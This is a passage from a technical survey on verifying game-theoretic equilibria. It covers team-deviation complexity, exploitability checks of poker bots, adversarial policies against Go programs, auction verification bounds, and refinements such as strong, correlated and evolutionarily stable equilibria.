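where b is the largest number of actions at any point. With a million positions and two actions, that is about 81 million if k is 3 and about 10¹⁶ if k is 20. The researchers also argued that no algorithm could confine the exponential growth to k alone, without b, but their argument assumed the exponential time hypothesis, discussed earlier.

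The problem becomes far harder if the game has a short description instead of a full tree. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete, even with only two team members and fewer rounds than states. Since P and NEXP are known to be different, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, regardless of whether P equals NP.

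The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board. Only certain types of tile may sit next to each other, and one corner needs a particular tile. In the game, two squares are chosen at random, and each team member learns the position of one of them and names a tile for it. The team loses if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit together, or if a member names the wrong tile for the special corner.

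Neither member knows which square the other has, so each needs a fixed answer for every square. The team can be sure not to lose only if both members use the same complete and valid tiling. A single player who saw both squares could choose two tiles that fit each time, even if no valid tiling of the whole board existed.

The board can be enormous because the game describes positions one binary digit at a time. A board with 2⁵⁰ squares on each side has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ squares in total, but 200 digits are enough to give both positions. The rules need to store only limited information about the positions, such as whether the squares are neighbours. The problem is just as hard when the two members' observations together reveal the full state.

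A false claim about such a team may have no short refutation, because the profitable deviation is a joint plan that may be exponentially long, like the list of tiles for the whole board.

If a communication channel makes every observation public, the team can act as one player with perfect recall, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that the problem then reduces to the single-player case. More limited communication may not make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. They also found polynomial-time algorithms for some teams whose members each affect and observe separate parts of the world while working towards particular goals.

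### Deciding how to check a player

One backward pass through the game tree gives a player's exact best response if the rules let the player remember everything they saw and did, the tree is small enough to traverse, and a single decision-maker has all the player's observations. A checker can test these conditions before looking for a profitable deviation. The table shows what happens when any of them fails.

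| Possible deviator | Full tree given | Short description given |
|---|---|---|
| One player who sees the state | polynomial time | P-complete |
| One player with perfect recall and a hidden state | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| A team with separate observations | NP-hard | NEXP-complete |

The entries give the worst-case difficulty of finding a best response when the other players' strategies are fixed and easy to evaluate. When the game tree is given, a single player who forgets observations is in the same category as teams.

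These questions are about the deviator, not the strategy in the claimed equilibrium. Some of the poker strategies that Johanson and colleagues tested came from simplified games in which players forget earlier information. A deviator in real poker can remember all of it, so they could still compute exact best responses. Allowing only equally forgetful deviators would have made the check harder and missed some ways to beat the strategy.

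In bridge, each partner sees cards that the other doesn't. A checker can test whether either partner gains by changing strategy alone, and any such gain refutes the claimed equilibrium. If neither partner can gain alone, the pair might still gain by changing their bidding system together.

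## Checking when the game can only be simulated

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, which gives the game more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The limit version that Johanson and colleagues checked exactly has about 10¹⁴. No computer can work backwards through the larger tree, but a program can still deal hands, choose actions using each strategy and record who wins. In Go, auctions with continuous bids and games between trained neural networks, a program can likewise simulate play but can't go through all the deviations.

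### Training one player against the rest

The usual method is to hold every player's strategy fixed except one and train the remaining player to earn as much as possible. Because the fixed players act as part of the environment, the checker can use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A perfectly trained player would play a best response. The checker reports how much more the trained strategy earns than the player's original one, then repeats the process for the other players.

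Let Gᵢ(x) be the most that player i can gain by deviating from profile x. If training produces a strategy y, then

uᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ≤ Gᵢ(x),

because y is one of the strategies over which Gᵢ(x) takes the maximum. If the left side is above ε, so is Gᵢ(x), and x is not an ε-equilibrium. If the left side is 0 or negative, the inequality doesn't limit how large Gᵢ(x) could be. Training therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, and only a successful search settles the question.

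Suppose a player chooses left or right 100 times, and the opponent, whose strategy is fixed, concedes only after one secret sequence of choices. The player gets 1 for that sequence and 0 for any other. A checker who tries a billion sequences a second for a century has about one chance in 400 billion of finding it. Every trial will almost certainly give 0, as it would in a game with no secret sequence, where the original strategy is a best response. But in this game the player could gain 1, the largest possible gain, by switching to the secret sequence.

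If a search finds a deviation that seems profitable, the deviation still needs to be tested on new games, because a strategy can look good by luck in the games used to train or select it. Testing one fixed deviation takes few games, however many strategies the player has. If the deviation gains 0.05 on average over 23,026 new pairs of games, where each pair has one game with the deviation and one without, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that its true average gain is at least 0.03.

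### Poker programs that lose more than folding

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading no-limit programs with a simple deviator called local best response, which needs no training. It tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the opponent could hold, and updates these probabilities after every action using Bayes' rule and the opponent's frozen strategy. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming nobody bets again.

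For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips, nobody has bet in this round, and the deviator has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. If the deviator bets 10, the opponent folds half the time, and the deviator beats the remaining hands 30% of the time. The bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5,

so the deviator bets. Its assumption about future betting is usually wrong, but it plays by the rules, so on average it can't win more than a best response would.

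The table shows the deviator's average winnings over 100,000 hands against each program, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The columns differ in which actions the deviator could consider and when. In the two columns for the last two rounds, it only checked or called in earlier rounds.

| Program | Fold or call | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | Two bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
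|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program with full card information | −424 | 1,607 | −536 | 2,403 |

A program that always folds loses 750 units, as in the limit game. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition, where fewer than 24 units separated the top three programs in their matches. Against a best response, each of the four competition programs would lose more than four times as much as it would by always folding.

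The lower bound also depends strongly on the search. Slumbot's strategy is the same in every column, but the bound ranges from 522 to 4,020. Letting the deviator consider more bets in every round often lowered the bound, because it bet heavily before it had learned much about the opponent's hand.

The last program treats every hand separately instead of grouping similar ones, but it plans for only a few bet sizes. When limited to two bet sizes, the local deviator lost 536 units per hand to it. A full best response limited to the same bets wins 90 units per hand. When the local deviator could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. A checker who stopped after the first test would have wrongly concluded that this highly exploitable program was sound.

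In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rule with a neural network and a tree search so that the method would work for other games. In several small games where they could compute the exact exploitability, the method found between 94.9% and 99.9% of it when tested against rough approximations of an equilibrium.

The trained deviator won 1,259 units per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot. This was more than the local deviator won when it could bet in every round, but less than a third of the local deviator's best result. Both results are lower bounds, so if the reconstruction was accurate, the larger one is the better estimate of Slumbot's exploitability. The trained deviator's good performance in small games didn't guarantee a tight bound in this larger one.

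### Trained opponents in Go

Timbers and colleagues also trained deviators against two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing against itself. The deviators won about 40% of games against the first version and 20% against the second, although the first was much stronger when the two played each other. They then trained a deviator against an opponent that searched very little at first and gradually searched more, and the deviator's win rate rose to about 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the results as win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations per move.

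Wang and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After patching that weakness, they trained another with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

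The baseline for the win rate is KataGo's play against itself, where each side wins half the games on average. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, an opponent that plays each colour in half the games and wins 97.3% of them gains an average of 0.473 by deviating. KataGo against itself is therefore far from an equilibrium.

The opponent that beats KataGo, a Go program, loses to human amateurs. A profitable deviation only has to do well against the frozen strategy, so a checker who tries only strong players can miss it. A Go expert on the team learned the opponent's trick and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

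KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original opponent then lost almost every game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents against later versions. One won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another used a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The researchers then trained their own defended version through nine rounds of attack and defence. It lost only a few percent of games to the opponents it had trained against, but a new opponent, using less than 5% of the defender's computing budget, won 81% of games. A third defence used a different type of neural network and also failed against ring attacks. Beating every known attacker checks a strategy only against deviations already found, and in Go these never included all the deviations that worked.

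### Work since 2025

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that computes exact exploitability for five large games. They used it to evaluate more than 7,000 training runs and found that algorithms designed specifically for such games did no better than generic ones. Before relying on a trained deviator or another search method in a game where the exact gain is unknown, a checker can use these five games to measure how much of the true gain the method finds.

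*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the training method to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained a separate deviator for each seat because the order of play might affect how much a player can gain. The deviators earned about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with little training, and less against later versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the deviators would also have earned less if its mistakes had only become harder to find.

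Many programs have still been tested only in matches. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) topped the public rankings of an online strategy game for two months and beat the strongest human players. KataGo also had an excellent record. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against fixed opponents can reward programs that exploit those opponents' flaws but are themselves easy to exploit. The paper therefore computes exact best responses, which is possible only in games small enough for the sequence form.

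In games with more than two players, methods that find exact equilibria don't scale to large games, and the methods that do scale aren't guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, according to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026).

### Why six-player poker was judged at the table

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, and judged it by its results against professionals. According to Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker*, the program's algorithms aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in games with more than two players, and it's unclear whether equilibrium is the right goal in those games.

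In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least a fixed average payoff against any opponent. A strategy from a six-player equilibrium has no such guarantee, because the other five may play something else. Facebook AI gives the example of players who choose points on a ring. Any equally spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each pick an equilibrium separately, one might go to 12 on a clock face as part of the arrangement 12, 4 and 8, another to 6 as part of 2, 6 and 10, and the third to 8. Each has followed an equilibrium strategy, but the gaps between them are 6, 2 and 4 hours instead of 4 hours each.

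A certificate would also have been very hard to produce. After excluding its own cards, a deviating player has to consider 1,225 possible opposing hands in the two-player game, and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ combinations of hands with five opponents.

Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments. In the first, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five drawn from 13 professionals. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the first experiment and 32 thousandths in the second.

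The second experiment is close to an equilibrium check, with a human as the deviator. Six copies of Pluribus would each win 0 on average over all the seats, and the professionals lost on average. Two skilled people therefore failed to find a profitable deviation over a few thousand hands. The first experiment shows that Pluribus can beat professionals, but it doesn't test the profile of six copies, because five of the six players used other strategies.

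### Upper bounds in auctions

To prove that no deviation gains more than ε, a checker has to account for strategies that the search never tried. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, do this for sealed-bid auctions in which values and bids can be any number in a range. They sample the other bidders' bids, compute the best average gain over a grid of values and alternative bids, and add a margin for any gain that the samples and the grid could have missed.

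The grid can miss a profitable deviation because a bidder's payoff jumps when their bid passes a rival's. Suppose a rival always bids 0.50, and a bidder with a value of 0.55 can test only multiples of 0.10. A bid of 0.50 doesn't win and 0.60 loses money, so no bid on the grid is profitable, but a bid of 0.51 would earn 0.04. In this auction, rounding a bid up to the grid costs at most one grid step, but with several items it can also change which bundle the bidder wins.

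Pieroth and Sandholm control this error by limiting how many jumps can occur close together. With payoffs between −1 and 1, suppose that at most v of the N samples have a jump within a distance w of any bid, and that payoffs change at a rate of at most L between jumps. Moving a bid by up to w then changes its average payoff by at most

((N − v)/N) · L · w + 2v/N.

If a rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the rival bids half of it, the bids are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. About 4% of them lie within 0.01 of any given bid, so with L = 1 the error is about 0.09. If the rival bids only 5% of the value, the bids all fall between 0 and 0.05, and about 40% of them can lie within 0.01 of a given bid. The error then rises to about 0.81, which is too large to be useful.

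The proof therefore assumes that values aren't too concentrated and that bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly as values change. Many known equilibrium strategies meet the condition on bids, but a strategy fails it if the bid stays the same over a range of values, as can happen when bidders have limited budgets.

The full bound includes the grid error several times and adds a sampling error of

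4 · √((2d/N) · ln(eN/d)) + 2 · √((2/N) · ln(2n/δ)),

where n is the number of bidders, δ is a chance of error and d measures how complicated the payoff rules are. With two bidders, d = 2 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.32 for 10,000 samples and 0.04 for a million. In auctions where people can bid on any bundle of items, d can grow slightly faster than 2 to the power of the number of items, so the guarantee quickly becomes impractical.

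When values are independent, the bound covers how much a bidder who already knows their value can gain by deviating. When values are related, Pieroth and Sandholm group similar observations and bound only the average gain before bidders learn their values. This second bound also depends on how much the distribution of the other bidders' information varies within each group, which is generally hard to compute.

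Some verification methods use a grid without such a margin. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) studies firms that compete over several stages, and searches all the strategies that fit on a grid of possible observations and actions. The estimated best response approaches the true one as the grid gets finer, but at any given grid size the method can miss a gain from deviating. The computation grows exponentially with the number of stages, so with 32 grid points the researchers could check only four stages.

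As in the earlier auction with five bidders, a gain can be small on average but larger in particular situations. All 150 learned auction profiles in *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) pass a threshold the researchers chose, 0.0005 times the number of bidders, but nine of them don't match the strategies the researchers expected.

### Testing against a chosen list of strategies

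In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers choose a short list of strategies, simulate combinations of them and build a payoff table from the results. If five interchangeable players each use one of six trading programs, there are 252 combinations to simulate, and the result is a small game that the earlier methods can check.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes several sources of error. The simulator may be inaccurate, the table reduces long sequences of decisions to a choice between whole programs, and the payoffs are noisy estimates. Sampling bounds can limit the error from noise. The earlier guarantee from Areyan Viqueria and colleagues for equilibria of an approximate model also holds in the other direction, so with high probability, every equilibrium of the simulated game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated table.

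Both games contain only the strategies on the list. If researchers simulate rock-paper-scissors with just rock and paper, they will correctly find that both players choosing paper is an equilibrium of that smaller game. In the full game, either player could win by switching to scissors, so it is not an equilibrium. Running more simulations of rock and paper makes their estimated payoffs more accurate but does not test scissors.

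A common remedy is to train a best response to the equilibrium of the small game, add it to the list of strategies, and repeat. Each profitable strategy found this way corrects an omission in the table. When training stops finding one, no player can gain by switching to another strategy on the list, but the only evidence about strategies outside the list is that the search didn't find a profitable one.

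### What to report

A report of such a check should identify the frozen profile exactly, including how much computation each player uses per move. The name "KataGo" alone is too vague, because the same network was much harder to beat when it searched more. The report should also give the payoff scale and the payoff that each player earns before deviating.

Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as the average of the players' largest possible gains from deviating, whereas ε limits each player's gain separately. With six players, an exploitability of 0.01 is consistent with one player gaining 0.06 and the others nothing.

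For a trained deviator, readers need to know which seats it played, which actions it could use, whether it could query the frozen strategies, and how much computing power the training took. The gain should be measured in new games and reported with a confidence interval. It also helps to show how the gain changed during training, because a gain that is still rising at the end suggests that more training would increase it. Results from games with known answers help readers judge the method. The report should also include failed searches, and describe them as "we found no gain above ε", not as "no player can gain more than ε".

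A claim that limits how much any player could gain by deviating needs to state the upper bound, the grid size, the number of samples, the chance of error and the evidence that the assumptions hold. If it covers only a list of strategies, the report should include the list and explain how the researchers chose it.

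## Checking against groups of players and for related equilibria

Every check so far lets one player deviate while the others keep their strategies. A profile can pass such a check even if several players could all do better by changing together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1959, no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains.

A group deviation changes one pure profile into another, and the group consists of the players whose strategies differ between the two. With n players and m strategies each, a pure profile therefore has mⁿ − 1 possible group deviations, one for each other pure profile. With 20 players and two strategies each, there are 1,048,575 group deviations to rule out, of which only 20 are by a single player.

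### A game that only groups can improve

Suppose each of 20 players either contributes a dollar to a common fund or keeps it. The organiser multiplies the fund by four and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 20 cents to every player. If nobody contributes, a player who starts contributing alone loses 80 cents, so the profile passes the single-player check.

If k players start contributing together, each of them gains 0.2k − 1 dollars. Groups of up to four lose money, groups of five break even, and groups of six or more gain. If all 20 contribute, each gains $3. Of the 1,048,575 group deviations, 1,026,876 make every member better off, so the profile is not a strong equilibrium.

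The players in the public-goods game are interchangeable, so a checker can test one group of each size, which takes 20 tests. In a game without such symmetry, the checker could limit the size of the groups, since there are only 190 pairs among 20 players and 4,950 among 100. But a checker who tested every group of up to five players in the public-goods game would try 21,699 deviations and find no gain.

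This game has no strong equilibrium, because any player who contributes can gain 80 cents by stopping. This is true even when everyone contributes, so players would break an agreement to contribute unless something enforced it. The definition of a strong equilibrium still counts such agreements as deviations, which makes it a very demanding standard.

A Pareto Nash equilibrium has to meet a weaker condition, that no other Nash equilibrium gives every player more. Contributing nothing is a Pareto Nash equilibrium because the game has no other Nash equilibrium. Every strong equilibrium is also a Pareto Nash equilibrium.

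Gottlob and colleagues give an example of a profile that fails both tests. Five friends each choose between a film and an opera, and care about who else goes. In one Nash equilibrium, Frank, Pauline and George are at the opera while Robert and Mary are at the film, and everyone gets 1. If everyone except George switches, all five get 2, and the result is another Nash equilibrium.

### Where the extra quantifier comes from

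Checking whether a strategy profile is a pure Nash equilibrium of a graphical game takes polynomial time. Gottlob and colleagues prove that checking whether it is a strong or Pareto equilibrium is coNP-complete, even if each player has at most three neighbours and a fixed number of actions, and we already know that the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a formula in disjunctive normal form is true for every setting of its variables. Some players set the variables, and others evaluate the formula's terms and pass the results up a tree. In the claimed equilibrium, the variable settings make the formula true, all the evaluations are correct, and every player gets a payoff of 1.

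The evaluators can also revolt. An evaluator who revolts can get a payoff of 2, but only if neighbouring evaluators revolt too and, at the bottom of the tree, the alternatives are false. Nobody gains by revolting alone. If some setting of the variables makes the whole formula false, the players who set the variables can switch to it while all the evaluators revolt, and everyone then gets 2. The original profile is strong exactly when no such setting exists. The successful revolt is itself a Nash equilibrium, so the same construction proves that the Pareto check is hard.

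A game has a strong equilibrium if there is a profile such that, for every group deviation, some member of the group fails to gain. Deciding whether an ordinary pure equilibrium exists is in NP, because a program can check a profile by testing its n(m − 1) single-player deviations one by one. A profile has exponentially many group deviations, so the "for every" condition adds another quantifier to the problem, which is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

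Gottlob and colleagues prove this by adding players who set a second group of variables and always receive a payoff of 1. These players can never gain, so they never join a group deviation. Their choices represent "there is", and the possible group deviations represent "for every".

A game has a Pareto equilibrium exactly when it has a pure Nash equilibrium, because moving repeatedly to an equilibrium that is better for everyone must eventually stop. Deciding whether a Pareto equilibrium exists is therefore only NP-complete, as it is for ordinary pure equilibria, even though recognising a Pareto equilibrium is harder.

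Checking whether a given set of strategies is a strong equilibrium becomes easy again in graphical games whose network of influences has no cycles. Suppose 100 shops stand in a line, each with two possible prices and a profit that depends only on its own price and those of the shops next door. A checker can move along the line, keeping track of the last two prices and whether any shop has changed its price. It discards a combination of prices as soon as a shop that changed its price fails to gain. This takes fewer than 2,000 steps, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 group deviations. Deciding whether a graphical game without cycles has any strong equilibrium is still NP-complete. If the input is a full payoff table, all these problems take polynomial time, because the table is longer than the list of group deviations.

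Gottlob and colleagues consider only pure deviations, but a group may gain by randomising even if it has no profitable pure deviation. Suppose two players each get 1 from the status quo and 0 if only one of them abandons it. If both abandon it, they play matching pennies, and the winner gets 3 and the loser 0. Any pure joint deviation leaves at least one player with 0. If both abandon the status quo and choose heads or tails by tossing fair coins, each gets 1.5 on average, so both gain.

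The problems remain hard when mixed profiles are allowed. Greco and Scarcello (2005) prove in *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* that checking whether a mixed profile is a Pareto equilibrium is coNP-hard, and that deciding whether a mixed strong equilibrium exists is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Recommendations from a mediator

Players can also coordinate by following a mediator's advice. In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, the mediator draws a pure profile from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

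Suppose two friends want to attend the same concert. The first gets 2 if both hear Bach and 1 if both hear Stravinsky, the second gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they go to different concerts. A mediator tosses one coin to pick a concert and tells both to go to it. If one friend obeys, the other gets 1 or 2 by obeying and 0 by disobeying, so neither has a reason to disobey. Each gets 1.5 on average. If they each tossed their own coin, they would miss each other half the time and average 0.75.

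Let μ(s) be the probability that the mediator draws profile s. For each player i, each recommended action a and each alternative b, the distribution has to satisfy

Σ μ(s) · [uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the profiles s in which player i's action is a. That makes nm(m − 1) conditions, or 200 for 100 players with two actions each. The difficulty is that μ can assign a separate probability to each of 2¹⁰⁰ profiles, so nobody could write down an arbitrary distribution, let alone check it.

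Every such game has a correlated equilibrium that uses very few profiles. The conditions are linear in μ, and by a standard result about linear programs, some solution has no more non-zero probabilities than there are conditions. The 100-player game has 201 conditions, including the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, so it has a correlated equilibrium that uses at most 201 profiles. Checking it takes two payoff calculations per player for each listed profile, or at most 40,200 in total.

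All these payoffs are at pure profiles, so the check is easy even in a circuit game with two actions per player, where checking a mixed Nash profile exactly can require solving a #P problem.

Finding such an equilibrium without going through all 2¹⁰⁰ profiles is harder. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 how to do it in polynomial time if each player has few enough actions to list and expected payoffs are easy to compute. Their algorithm puts a weight on each of the 200 possible ways to disobey. For any weights, it can construct a mixed profile in which the weighted gains from disobeying add up to zero.

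Suppose a player has two actions, and switching from action 0 to action 1 has weight 3 while the reverse switch has weight 1. The player chooses action 0 with probability 1/4 and action 1 with probability 3/4, so that probability times weight is the same for both switches (1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1). Switching from 1 to 0 loses exactly what switching from 0 to 1 gains, so the weighted gains cancel regardless of what the other players do. The algorithm tries a series of weights and collects a mixed profile for each. After polynomially many steps, some mixture of the collected profiles satisfies all the conditions.

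The result is a short list of mixed profiles with a probability for each. A checker can verify it by computing the expected gain from each act of disobedience in each profile, then averaging. Jiang and Leyton-Brown later corrected a problem with numerical precision in the algorithm. Their version replaces each mixed profile with a single pure one, so it outputs a short list of pure profiles.

### When players see their whole plan in advance

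In a game with several stages, a recommendation can be a policy that covers every situation the player might face. A player who sees the whole policy before play begins may learn something about later stages that makes it worthwhile to disobey in an earlier one.

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* by adding a first stage to the concert game. The first friend can take a payoff of 1.25 and stop, or continue to the concert game, where the mediator's coin gives an average of 1.5. A friend whose policy is "continue, then Stravinsky" expects only 1 and gains 0.25 by stopping, so the distribution is not an equilibrium. A checker who replaced the concert game with its average payoff would wrongly accept it, because 1.5 is more than 1.25.

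The paper concerns Markov games, in which everyone sees the current state, all players act at once, and their actions affect the next state. Even with 50 states and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰ policies that choose an action based only on the current state, and each might make a different deviation profitable.

At each state, the paper's solution uses a correlated equilibrium in which a player expects the same payoff from obeying any recommendation. The mediator draws the recommendations independently at each state. Seeing the whole policy then doesn't change what a player expects to earn from reaching a state, so working backwards through the stages gives the right answer for every policy at once.

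With this method, Anagnostides and colleagues can compute an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, as long as the number of players is fixed. For n players, S states, H stages and at most A actions, the main factor in the running time is

S · (AH/ε)^O(n).

The exponent grows with the number of players, and the paper proves that this growth is hard to avoid if recommendations are independent across states. With many players, computing such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-stage games with two actions per player at each state and ε of order 1/n. With three players and a constant number of states, the problem is PPAD-hard if ε is exponentially small.

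### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

A refinement of Nash equilibrium adds a requirement to exclude implausible equilibria. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose A by mistake, A is the better choice.

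Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975) excludes this equilibrium. A profile is trembling-hand perfect if there are mistakes, as small as we like, against which every player's strategy remains a best response. The players must make these mistakes independently, and each must use every action with positive probability. The definition requires only that some such pattern exists, so a checker may have to search for one.

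With two players, this search is easy. *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (Miltersen, 2008) explains that an equilibrium of a two-player game is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is dominated. A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better. Linear programming can test this in polynomial time.

Miltersen proves that the check is NP-hard with three players, even for a pure profile and a full payoff table. Checking whether the same profile is a Nash equilibrium takes only a few comparisons per player.

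The proof starts with any three-player game and adds an action called "stay out" for each player. Players 2 and 3 always get 0. Player 1 gets a fixed payoff r if anyone stays out, and the original game's payoff otherwise. Everyone staying out is a Nash equilibrium because no one's payoff changes if a single player switches to another action.

Entering affects player 1's payoff only if players 2 and 3 both enter by mistake. If players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 below r in the original game, their mistakes can follow the strategies that do so, and player 1 is right to stay out. If player 1 can always get more than r against them, staying out is never a best response to their mistakes. So the check amounts to deciding whether players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 below r.

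For example, suppose players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails, and player 1 gets 1 for guessing both choices correctly and 0 otherwise. If players 2 and 3 each flip a fair coin, player 1's expected payoff is 1/4 for any guess. They cannot reduce player 1's best expected payoff below 1/4, because at least one of the four possible guesses is right with probability 1/4 or more. Everyone staying out is therefore perfect if r is 0.3 but not if r is 0.2.

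A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold that player. A linear program can compute it when there is only one opponent. With two opponents who randomise independently, the problem becomes non-linear, and *The myth of the folk theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) proved that even approximating the value is NP-hard. *Approximability and parameterized complexity of minmax values* (2008) also studies when the value is irrational.

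Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements*, extend the hardness result to several other refinements. They also prove that the check is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots of whole numbers with a given number. Nobody knows whether that comparison is in NP, because two different sums can match to a very large number of digits.

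According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Hansen proved in 2019 that checking whether a profile is perfect in a three-player game is complete for ∃ℝ. This class contains the problems that ask whether some real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities. It includes NP and lies within PSPACE. A "yes" answer may depend on irrational probabilities, so there may be no short proof that a profile is perfect.

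*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) notes that finding a refined equilibrium is mostly no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Populations and invaders

Evolutionary game theory applies equilibrium to large populations whose members meet in random pairs. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants using any other strategy τ would do worse than the rest of the population. In a two-player game, this requires that no τ does better against σ than σ does. If τ does equally well against σ, then σ must also do better against τ than τ does against itself.

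In the Hawk-Dove game, two doves get 1 each, a hawk gets 2 from a dove and leaves it with 0, and two hawks get −1 each. Playing Hawk and Dove with probability 1/2 each is a Nash equilibrium, and every strategy gets 1/2 against it, so the first condition gives only ties. For a mutant that plays Hawk with probability p, the second condition requires the equilibrium strategy's payoff against the mutant, 3/2 − 2p, to exceed the mutant's payoff against itself, 1 − 2p². The difference is 2(p − 1/2)², which is positive for every p other than 1/2, so the equilibrium strategy is evolutionarily stable.

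When players have many actions, checking the second condition can require a difficult search. One example is a two-player game based on the earlier problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends. Each player either names a user or chooses "home". If at least one player chooses home, both get 1 − 1/600. Otherwise, they get 1 each if they name two friends, 1/2 if they name the same user, and 0 if they name two strangers.

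Every strategy does equally well against home, so the second condition decides whether home is stable. A mutant that picks at random from c mutual friends meets its own choice 1/c of the time, so its average payoff against itself is

(1/c) · 1/2 + (1 − 1/c) = 1 − 1/(2c).

With 300 mutual friends, the mutant earns as much against itself as home earns against it, and a tie makes home unstable. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that no other mixture does better than spreading evenly over the largest group of mutual friends. Home is therefore stable exactly when there is no group of 300 mutual friends.

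Checking whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable in a two-player game is coNP-complete, which follows from work by Etessami and Lochbihler and by Nisan. Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, proves that deciding whether any such strategy exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This problem again has two quantifiers, since some strategy must resist every mutant.

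Conitzer's proof arranges the members of a network in rows of cells. A candidate strategy picks one cell from each row, and a mutant can succeed only if the chosen cells contain a large enough group of mutual friends. A stable strategy exists exactly when some choice of cells contains no such group. The proof also duplicates each of the mutants' own actions, so that no stable strategy can use one, because a mutant could use the copy instead and do equally well.

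Conitzer finds it ironic that stable strategies, often taken to describe how a simple process reaches equilibrium, are computationally harder than Nash equilibria. He also notes that they may be easy to find in most games that arise in practice.

The check seems to get harder when more than two individuals meet at once, because a mutant's payoff is then a polynomial of higher degree. Blanc and Hansen (2022) prove in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* that the check with five players is complete for ∀ℝ, the counterpart of ∃ℝ for statements about all real numbers.

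### Games that never end

Some models have no last round to work backwards from. A server and its users, for example, may respond to one another indefinitely. Computer scientists often model this as a game in which play moves forever between positions on a graph. Payoffs depend on the whole path and may be, for instance, the average reward per step.

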